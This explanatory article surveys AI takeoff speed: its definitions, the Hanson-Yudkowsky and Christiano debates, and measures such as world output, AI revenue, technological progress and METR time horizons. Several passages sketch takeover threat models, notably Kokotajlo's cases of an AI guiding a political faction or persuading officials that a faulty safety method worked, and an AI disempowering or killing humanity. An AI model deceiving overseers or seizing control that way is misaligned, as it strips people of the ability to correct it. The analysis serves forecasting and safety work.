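# AI takeoff speed: how to measure it, what drives it, and what evolution can tell us

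## What takeoff means and why its speed is disputed

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it. Some writers also use the word for the transition from AI with small effects on the world to AI that transforms it. Published scenarios last anywhere from minutes to centuries, partly because writers disagree about how technology grows and partly because they use "fast" and "slow" to describe different quantities.

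Takeoff speed is a separate matter from an AI timeline, which is a forecast of when some milestone arrives. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match human researchers in 2028. If one expects vastly superhuman AI by that Christmas and the other expects it in 2045, they agree about the first milestone and disagree completely about takeoff. The two questions do interact, though, and in a direction that surprises people. Tom Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, points out that, for a given difficulty of training human-level AI, a faster takeoff puts that AI later, because the weaker systems before it do less to speed up research. A slow takeoff goes with weaker systems that already do a great deal, and so with a world that starts changing sooner. Hence the complaint in the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*: readers predictably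 hear "slow" and conclude that AI is far off. Another post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, makes the case for just the combination that the word hides. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can.)

Davidson also distinguishes capability takeoff, the growth in what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, the growth in their effects on the world. A fast capability takeoff leads to a slow impact takeoff if regulation and safety concerns keep very capable AI out of most workplaces and those barriers fall over decades. Impact could also grow faster than capability, because more advanced systems may be easier to adopt, so that effects delayed for years arrive together. In Davidson's extreme case, AI has almost no economic effect until a system with its own goals forcibly disempowers humanity.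 Davidson thinks impact is probably more important than capability and harder to forecast, since more things influence it.

### Compute, software and effective compute

Much of the modern discussion uses a few terms from AI training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Software progress is improvement in algorithms, data and training methods that gets more capability out of the same compute. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* combine the two into effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.

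Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and, a year later, a successor with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In the meantime, its researchers have found methods that reach any given level of ability with half the compute. The successor's effective compute, meaning the compute needed to match it using the first year's methods, is 6 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the original. If the company had bought no new chips, effective compute would still have doubled. Much of the argument over takeoff is about how far software improvements alone could raise effective compute once AI does the research.

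In the slides' framework, effective compute determines how capable an AI is, and capability determines how many tasks it can automate. Automation then attracts more investment and speeds up hardware progress, and both lead to better AI. Tying capability to effective compute alone is a simplification, since models with equal effective compute may be good at different things, but it gives forecasters a quantity they can use in calculations.

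### Steady growth, acceleration and jumps

Doubling times distinguish three patterns of growth that are easy to confuse. The table shows a measure of AI capability that starts at 1 and takes 12 months to double for the first time. In the steady case, every later doubling also takes 12 months. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. In the case with a jump, growth is steady except at month 24, when a new method raises the measure from 4 to 32 overnight.

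| Level reached | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Steady growth with one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | month 12 | month 12 | month 12 |
| 4 | month 24 | month 22 | month 24 |
| 8 | month 36 | month 29 | month 24 |
| 32 | month 60 | month 40 | month 24 |
| 1,024 | month 120 | month 54 | month 84 |

Steady exponential growth feels fast to live through, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Accelerating growth looks almost the same at first, but its percentage growth rate keeps rising. If its pattern continued, the accelerating column would pass through infinitely many doublings by month 60, so some limit must slow it before then. The jump is a discontinuity, a level far above what anyone would have predicted by extrapolating the past trend. Its size can be measured in years of earlier progress, and here it equals three years' worth at once.

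In the bottom row, the accelerating curve, which has no jump, reaches 1,024 two and a half years before the curve that has one. Continuous progress can therefore be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, yet nobody would want to ski down. The essay discusses a forecast in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

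Whether growth counts as a discontinuity also depends on the trend the observer fits. Someone who saw only the first doubling, which took 12 months, and assumed that pace would continue would expect a level of about 10 at month 40, when the actual level is 32. Someone who had noticed the doublings getting shorter would be much less surprised.

### How the dispute arose

The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good thought this would more probably than not happen within the twentieth century. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the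 idea on a blog, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects their exchanges. Yudkowsky argued in the post *Hard takeoff* (2008) that an AI rewriting its own thinking should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", with few outcomes in between. Hanson replied that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also expressed takeoff speed as the effort going into making a system smarter divided by the difficulty of doing so.

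By 2018 the leading defender of gradual takeoff was the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that a cruder version of a powerful technology is usually easier to build and nearly as useful, so weaker AI will have transformed the world before the strongest kind exists. His "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards, with world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. The two camps also overlap. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, reports that Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance. A recurring argument was that humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees in a short stretch of evolutionary time, and that AI might do something similar. In 2021, the year Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the subject at length, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum reviewed the arguments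 from biology. It ended with questions about which measures of takeoff matter most, what drives its speed, and whether evolutionary analogies count for little beside the other arguments. Its author had no firm view on how much weight the analogies deserve.

### Why speed matters to decisions

Takeoff speed matters most obviously because it affects warning time. Davidson asks how long before the point of no return people would get clear evidence of the danger. In a faster takeoff, they would have less time to respond, and fewer people would probably be paying attention. Warning time also depends on how long the project stays secret, as an exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky shows. Yudkowsky had said that the argument for a FOOM did not require it to happen in a week and would also apply if it took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have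 a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

Takeoff speed also affects how much time people have to correct mistakes. Before developers build AI that could cause a catastrophe, they may build AI that is very similar but could not cause one. Davidson expects safety research on these earlier systems to be especially valuable, and a fast takeoff shortens the time available for it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the concern that problems will arrive much faster than human institutions are built to handle, which rules out long deliberation and slow trial and error. A slower takeoff complicates planning in a different way, because it gives AI below human level time to reshape geopolitics, and a detailed plan made beforehand may no longer fit.

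A faster takeoff also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. A developer might be six months ahead of its nearest rival on the same curve. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 40% ahead on whatever scale is used, but if it doubles every month, they are ahead by a factor of 64. This arithmetic is behind the fear that a fast takeoff could give one company or state a decisive advantage over everyone else. It assumes that the rival gains nothing from the leader's work, and Hanson had reasons to doubt that. When more information leaks between competitors and they share more standards, they copy the best design more, and the gap shrinks. Hanson thought leakier information was the main reason that farming and industry gave their winners a less lopsided advantage than some earlier innovations had.

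The post *Redefining Fast Takeoff* disputes the assumption in all of this that calendar time is the scarce resource. If AI made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, they could do about eight years of work at today's pace in one month. The post proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful safety work humanity can do between human-level and superintelligent AI. A commenter made the good objection that nobody knows how much work the problem needs, and that output in a crisis varies unpredictably, as it did in the Second World War. Another difficulty is that writing code may become 100 times faster while passing laws and negotiating treaties do not, so a takeoff that is slow for technical responses can still be fast for political ones.

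The 2021 forum post suggested addressing this by reversing the usual question. Instead of asking whether society could do a particular thing in time if takeoff happened at some rate, one would ask what rate would leave enough time to do it. In an invented case, a government needs 18 months to get from clear evidence of danger to a working system of controls, and the evidence appears five doublings of capability before the danger. The controls arrive in time only if doublings take at least 3.6 months on average, and this can be worked out without deciding whether that rate counts as "fast". The post also questioned why the debate had settled on two months versus two years rather than two years versus twenty. Once the question is reversed, which timescales matter depends on the response one has in mind.

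### Four tests for a measure

A threshold like 3.6 months is useful only if someone can tell how fast AI is progressing, and the available measures suit different purposes. A measure used to make decisions has to change before the outcome that matters occurs. Economic statistics are weak for this purpose because, as Davidson notes, the economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

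People also need to be able to observe an indicator in time to act on it, rather than reconstruct it five years later. Davidson prefers to measure the interval between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The percentage of tasks AI could automate would change early enough, but no statistical office publishes it, and Davidson concedes that most such quantities have no straightforward measurement today.

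It matters more that a measure is hard to game once it has consequences. If crossing some level triggers a legal duty or attracts investors, developers have a reason to change the number without changing what it is meant to measure. One of the rough examples in *Redefining Fast Takeoff* is the number of AI safety papers published between human-level and superintelligent AI. A laboratory with AI that writes papers could double that number in an afternoon.

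The remaining test is whether the measure fits into a model of the causes, so that a forecaster can work out how a chip shortage or a newly automated research task would change it. Effective compute meets this test because chips and algorithms enter it as separate factors. Bostrom's three durations don't meet it on their own, because they only describe the outcome. A measure that does well on one test often does poorly on another. World output has a long record and would be very hard for any one company to fake, but it changes late in a takeoff. The share of tasks that AI could automate fits easily into a growth model, but nobody can measure it yet.

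## Measuring takeoff by its effects on the economy and on technology

The best-known test of takeoff speed uses world output, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide. Christiano set it out in his February 2018 blog post "Takeoff Speeds", and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives the exact wording. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. He treated output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He also expected AI that could raise growth to about 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

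Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, a rate at which output doubles in about 23 years. So even a "slow" takeoff involves growth about six times as fast as today's, sustained for four years.

AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. It searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for any doubling in n years that no doubling in 4n years had preceded, and found two cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the test, so it counts as slow. None of this is strong evidence, because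 the ancient figures are close to guesswork.

 The two exceptions do show that the pattern can break when people adopt a new way of producing things.

A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's test and still be abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* models AI as a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI produced almost nothing. If human output also grows by 3% a year, total output grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the four years before the one-year doubling. Output multiplies by 2.2 over those four years, so takeoff is slow by the test, although the world has gone from ordinary growth to doubling every year in about half a decade. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces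 only an eighth as much as people. Output has then risen by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast. In this model, takeoff is slow if AI output grows by less than roughly threefold a year and fast if it grows by more.

### Losing control before growth accelerates

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that economic output is a poor guide to what people want to know about takeoff. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects them to coincide therefore has to argue for it.

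Kokotajlo gives several ways in which humans could lose control to AI before economic growth speeds up. New abilities tend to appear first in expensive systems, and an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction long before it was cheap enough to replace many workers. Taking power could also be faster than speeding up the world economy, which requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not even need conquest if it could persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it added little to economic output.

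He would rather call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, smaller failures give warning, the important AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, no single project dominates, and the world has already become strange. Two of his invented cases show how this measure can disagree with Christiano's test. In one, profitable AI and obvious research progress alarm everyone years in advance, but robots and self-driving cars spread so late that growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, so a four-year doubling of output still comes before a one-year doubling, and the test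 counts the takeoff as slow.

Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output, by his reading, was still growing on its old trend. A critic replied that growth in the leading countries was already extraordinary. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries and 0.18% for the world as a whole. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would presumably accelerate there first, and he conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought. However, an AI that is secret or too expensive to deploy widely would be just as hard to detect in American output as in world output.

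Christiano was not persuaded either. According to Kokotajlo, he expected AI products to have such short development cycles that companies could deploy them, and speed up the economy, before much better versions existed. A related objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can seize control, so growth should accelerate somewhat before AI can take over. Kokotajlo answers that noticeable acceleration might require automating 30% of human tasks, and that AI that capable could probably also cause a point of no return. Neither side has shown which would come first, and Kokotajlo grants that growth could accelerate years before control is lost. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that either could come years before the other, which seems right.

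Yudkowsky objected to the test because he mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, leaving no period of 30% growth to record. Economic output could also fail to reflect a takeoff if regulation kept capable AI out of most workplaces, as in Davidson's slow impact takeoff. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* adds that researchers might still use those systems freely in AI safety work.

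### Output when prices collapse

Even if AI does transform the economy, the change is hard to measure. Statisticians calculate real output by valuing the quantities produced in different years at a common set of prices, and when prices change a lot, the result depends heavily on which prices they use. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, gives an example with two goods, in which a new technique makes brass ten times cheaper and people buy five times as much of it.

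| | Price of apples | Units of apples | Price of brass | Units of brass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 3 | $1 | 3 |
| Year 1 | $1 | 3 | $0.10 | 15 |

At year 0 prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At year 1 prices, it rises 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. The same change in apple and brass production therefore meets Christiano's standard of a one-year doubling at year 0 prices but falls far short of it at year 1 prices.

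Statisticians usually calculate real output using recent prices, which give little weight to goods that have become cheap. Wentworth concludes that real output mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. American real output has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion. Measured output could still grow smoothly after a huge jump in AI, because it would mostly reflect the goods that AI had not made cheap.

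Commenters on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean* made two good replies. The first was that official statisticians know about the problem. Since 1996 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has used chaining, which compares each year with the next and links the comparisons. Its formula measures growth at each of the two years' prices and takes the geometric mean of the results. For apples and brass, this gives growth of 102%. The second reply was that a cheap good often deserves a low weight. The billionth transistor does less for people than the first thousand did, and over short periods real output correctly counts a small increase in any good at the price buyers would pay for it.

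These replies defend real output better for ordinary years than for a takeoff. If AI packs decades of price changes into a few years, even neighbouring years may differ too much for the short-period defence to work. New goods are also hard to account for, since nobody knows what a smartphone would have cost in 1960. One commenter imagined a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. It would add a great deal to measured output if it started out expensive and gradually got cheaper, but very little if it were almost free from the first day. In that case it could even shrink measured output by destroying much of the healthcare industry. The statistics capture less of an improvement the more suddenly it arrives, which is a drawback when using them to measure takeoff speed.

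### Revenue as an earlier signal

AI already affects output, but so far largely through spending on building it. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports that the IMF regards AI investment as a boost to demand and thinks it remains to be seen whether higher productivity will follow. AI developers' revenue reflects the work AI does more directly, because customers pay for that work.

AI companies' revenue is usually given as a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August. Companies with more than a billion dollars of revenue rarely double it in a year. But $105 billion is only about a thousandth of world output, so a boom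 of this size barely shows in growth figures. If the run rate quadrupled every year, it would reach about $27 trillion in four years. If takeoff is gradual, AI should earn roughly that much before growth becomes explosive.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In spring 2026 he found that annual growth in the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI had risen from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. This rise could reflect acceleration, but it could also occur because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third,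 although neither company has sped up. If the smaller company is also taking customers from the larger one, its growth must slow once few are left to take. Todd therefore proposed watching whether Anthropic kept up its growth rate after overtaking OpenAI or slowed towards OpenAI's rate.

*OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, with no recent growth, and notes that Anthropic counts its revenue differently. Revenue can grow faster or slower than capability, so OpenAI's models may have kept improving during a flat month or two, and Anthropic's models did not necessarily become three times as capable when its revenue tripled in the first quarter.

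Forecasters have also used revenue to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. One group fitted a curve relating the leading developer's annual revenue to an index of AI capability, then guessed how much revenue would correspond to AI that fully automates coding. The predicted date depends as much on the guess as on the curve, and the group gave more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Revenue also depends on prices, on how many chips a company can get, and on how it divides them between customers and its own research. The division of chips is the most worrying factor, because a developer that believed its AI could greatly speed up research might stop selling access and keep the chips for itself. Its revenue would then fall just as takeoff began.

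Kokotajlo thought the stock-market value of leading AI companies was a significantly better proxy than world output. Investors pay for expected profits, so market value can rise years before revenue does. But it can also rise because investors are too optimistic, and a change in interest rates will move it without any change in AI.

### Years of progress per calendar year

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures takeoff by progress in physical technology rather than in money. She starts with the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved technologies such as batteries, materials, robots, industrial chemistry and spacecraft over the past 20 years. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year.

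In Cotra's fast scenario, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology changes little. Then, in months, weeks or even days, the AI creates technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. In her slow scenario, the feedback loop needs robots and factories as well as software, so acceleration is more gradual and people see physical signs of it before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks expect neither scenario, and think instead that automated research would speed progress up modestly or only prevent a slowdown that was coming anyway.

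Before AI automates all scientific thinking, physical technology looks much the same in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one heading for none, with ordinary batteries and factories in both. Only the slow scenario gives early physical evidence. Cotra adds on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that a chart of AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout the fast scenario. She chose physical technology as her measure because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies.

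By this measure, if technology advances by 400 years per calendar year, a six-month lead in AI becomes a two-century lead in weapons. Calculating the multiplier would be difficult. If batteries have improved by 5% a year and then improve by 28% in one year, they have made about five years of progress. If spacecraft make one year of progress in the same period, the overall figure depends on how much weight each field gets, which is a version of the weighting problem in price indices. A technology close to its physical limits also cannot make centuries of progress.

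In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra and her host discussed forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth, which ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. Cotra attributes the gap to two readings of history. People who expect little change point out that growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year through electrification, television and computers, each of which helped to sustain growth without visibly raising it. People who expect explosive change look back 10,000 years and see growth rates multiplying, because larger populations had more ideas, and better ideas fed larger populations. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, that loop could start again without the delay of raising children to adulthood.

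Sceptics have heard many predictions of revolution and expect the latest one to overlook bottlenecks, as earlier ones did. Their opponents find that the bottlenecks people name would bring growth down from 1,000%, but not to 2% or even 10%. People also mean different things by AGI. Cotra recalls a panel on which seven or eight of ten speakers expected AI that could do everything humans can by 2030, and eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed them, they fell back on a much weaker definition of AGI. Measuring takeoff from that weaker milestone makes it look longer.

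### How the measures score

The table applies the four tests for a measure from the previous section. Most of the entries are matters of degree.

| Measure | Changes early enough | People can observe it in time | Hard to game | Fits a causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
| Leading country's output | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Kokotajlo's five conditions | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
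| AI developers' revenue | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| AI developers' market value | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Pace of physical technology | Poor if takeoff is fast, good if slow | Poor | Fair | Good |

World output scores only "fair" on observation because confirming a four-year doubling takes four years, although unusual growth would be obvious sooner. Kokotajlo's conditions describe the period when people could still act, but two observers might disagree about whether the world had become strange enough to meet them. Todd praises revenue as a measure, but it loses a mark for gaming because a run rate depends on which month a company extrapolates and what it counts as its own sales. Physical technology fits a causal model well because the model can treat researchers, laboratories and factories as separate inputs, but no statistical office publishes the multiplier.

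Revenue is the most useful of these measures for someone who needs a warning in the next year or two, as long as developers keep selling their best systems. If a developer keeps them in-house, all the economic measures could show no sign of rising capability, and an outsider would have to test what the AI can do.

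## Measuring takeoff by what AI systems can do

Forecasters use tests of what AI can do to measure takeoff speed by timing how long AI takes to get from one milestone to another, tracking how fast scores rise on a capability scale, or looking for jumps above a past trend.

### Time between milestones

Bostrom measures takeoff as the time between when a machine roughly matches human ability and when its intellect vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. The start is hard to date because AI does not reach human level at everything at once. A computer beat the best human chess player in 1997, but computers were still poor at conversation twenty years later.

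Davidson's interval avoids some of this because it runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means, roughly, that organisations would profit from automating a task and could do so within a year if they prioritised it. A task therefore counts even if law or habit keeps a person doing it. Davidson estimates the interval partly from the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the effective compute needed at the end of the interval to that needed at the start. The definition's weakness is that a few remaining tasks can greatly lengthen the interval. If AI can do 99% of tasks 24 months after the interval begins and the last 1% after 36 months, that 1% makes takeoff 50% longer, however little those tasks matter.

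The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a ladder of milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a weaker condition than full automation. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 1 unit of software without AI, the AI could produce 1.1 without them, and together they produce 5. The company would rather keep the AI than the engineers, so it has passed the milestone, but losing the engineers would still cut its output by 78%.

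The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which does the work of the best human AI researchers, but faster, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The measured speed of takeoff depends heavily on which milestones we choose. In a hypothetical history, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in month 0. The Automated Coder arrives in month 14 and the Superhuman AI Researcher in month 24. In month 32, AI can do every cognitive task about as well as an ordinary professional. Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in month 36, and Bostrom's superintelligence in month 48.

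| Start of takeoff | End of takeoff | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | 32 months |
| Automated Coder | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 22 months |
| Human-level AI | Bostrom's superintelligence | 16 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 12 months |

Two forecasters could agree on every date here and still report takeoffs of 32 and 12 months if they used different start and end milestones. Published takeoff lengths are comparable only after someone converts them to the same milestones, which requires a forecast for the milestones in between.

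### METR's time horizon

Milestones don't measure the progress made between them, so forecasters also want a continuous scale. The one they use most is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

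To build the scale, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. The AI then attempts each task several times, usually six, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

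log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human in minutes, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how much the AI's log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t at which log₂(t) = α/β. For a hypothetical AI with α = 4 and β = 0.5, that is 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. This AI would have a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 28% chance on a 16-hour task, and its 80% horizon would be 37 minutes.

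People often misread the result. An AI with a four-hour horizon usually spends much less than four hours on the four-hour tasks it completes, since it is usually several times faster than people. Its chance of success also varies from one four-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes under the original version of the test. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

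The table gives estimates for some leading models on the second version of the test. The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
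| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, she thought that guess was much too conservative.

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR's January 2026 figures are 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Part of the recent speed comes from the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its first set of 170 tasks with 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models' estimates fell and newer ones' rose. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of three and a half months and predicts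 a slowdown once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, takes up a large share of developers' computing power. A commenter pointed out that the 80% horizon looked closer to its older, slower trend.

Forecasters use this slope to date the milestones by guessing what horizon each one requires. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for the Automated Coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, this moves the milestone's forecast date about six months earlier, even though the measured trend hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project still considers the trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

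### Where the time horizon fails

The test ran short of hard tasks in 2026. Of the 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The longest task takes 30 hours, according to Todd. When a model solves nearly every task, there is very little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Small modelling choices also affect higher estimates more. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fit lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

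METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is expected, because doubling every task's length doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the growth rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and the true trend would be faster than the published one.

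A doubling also may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian allowed task difficulty to vary freely with the time humans need and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years required little improvement in ability. Growth since then has been fast even though the models were already past that range.

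The tasks are the largest problem for measuring takeoff. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR compares the people who attempt them to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. Research is rarely like that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, adds evidence on work relevant to AI research. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

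*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. For the same models, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the extrapolation was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Critics replied that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead.

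A constant 33-fold gap would delay each level by about five doublings without changing the speed of takeoff. A widening gap would change it, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Four months of data from one company is not much, but comparing these growth rates is the right way to keep checking whether the gap is widening.

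### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader scale can include tests that nobody has timed people on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each AI model, called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Todd counted 37 benchmarks in the index in spring 2026. A statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, which is similar to how examiners compare pupils who sat different papers.

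Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 90% on an easy test, while B scores 20% and model C 50% on a hard test. In log-odds, B is 1.8 ahead of A and C is 1.4 ahead of B. If both tests separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, C is 3.2 ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test. New benchmarks can therefore replace saturated ones while keeping scores comparable over time, provided enough models take both the old and new tests.

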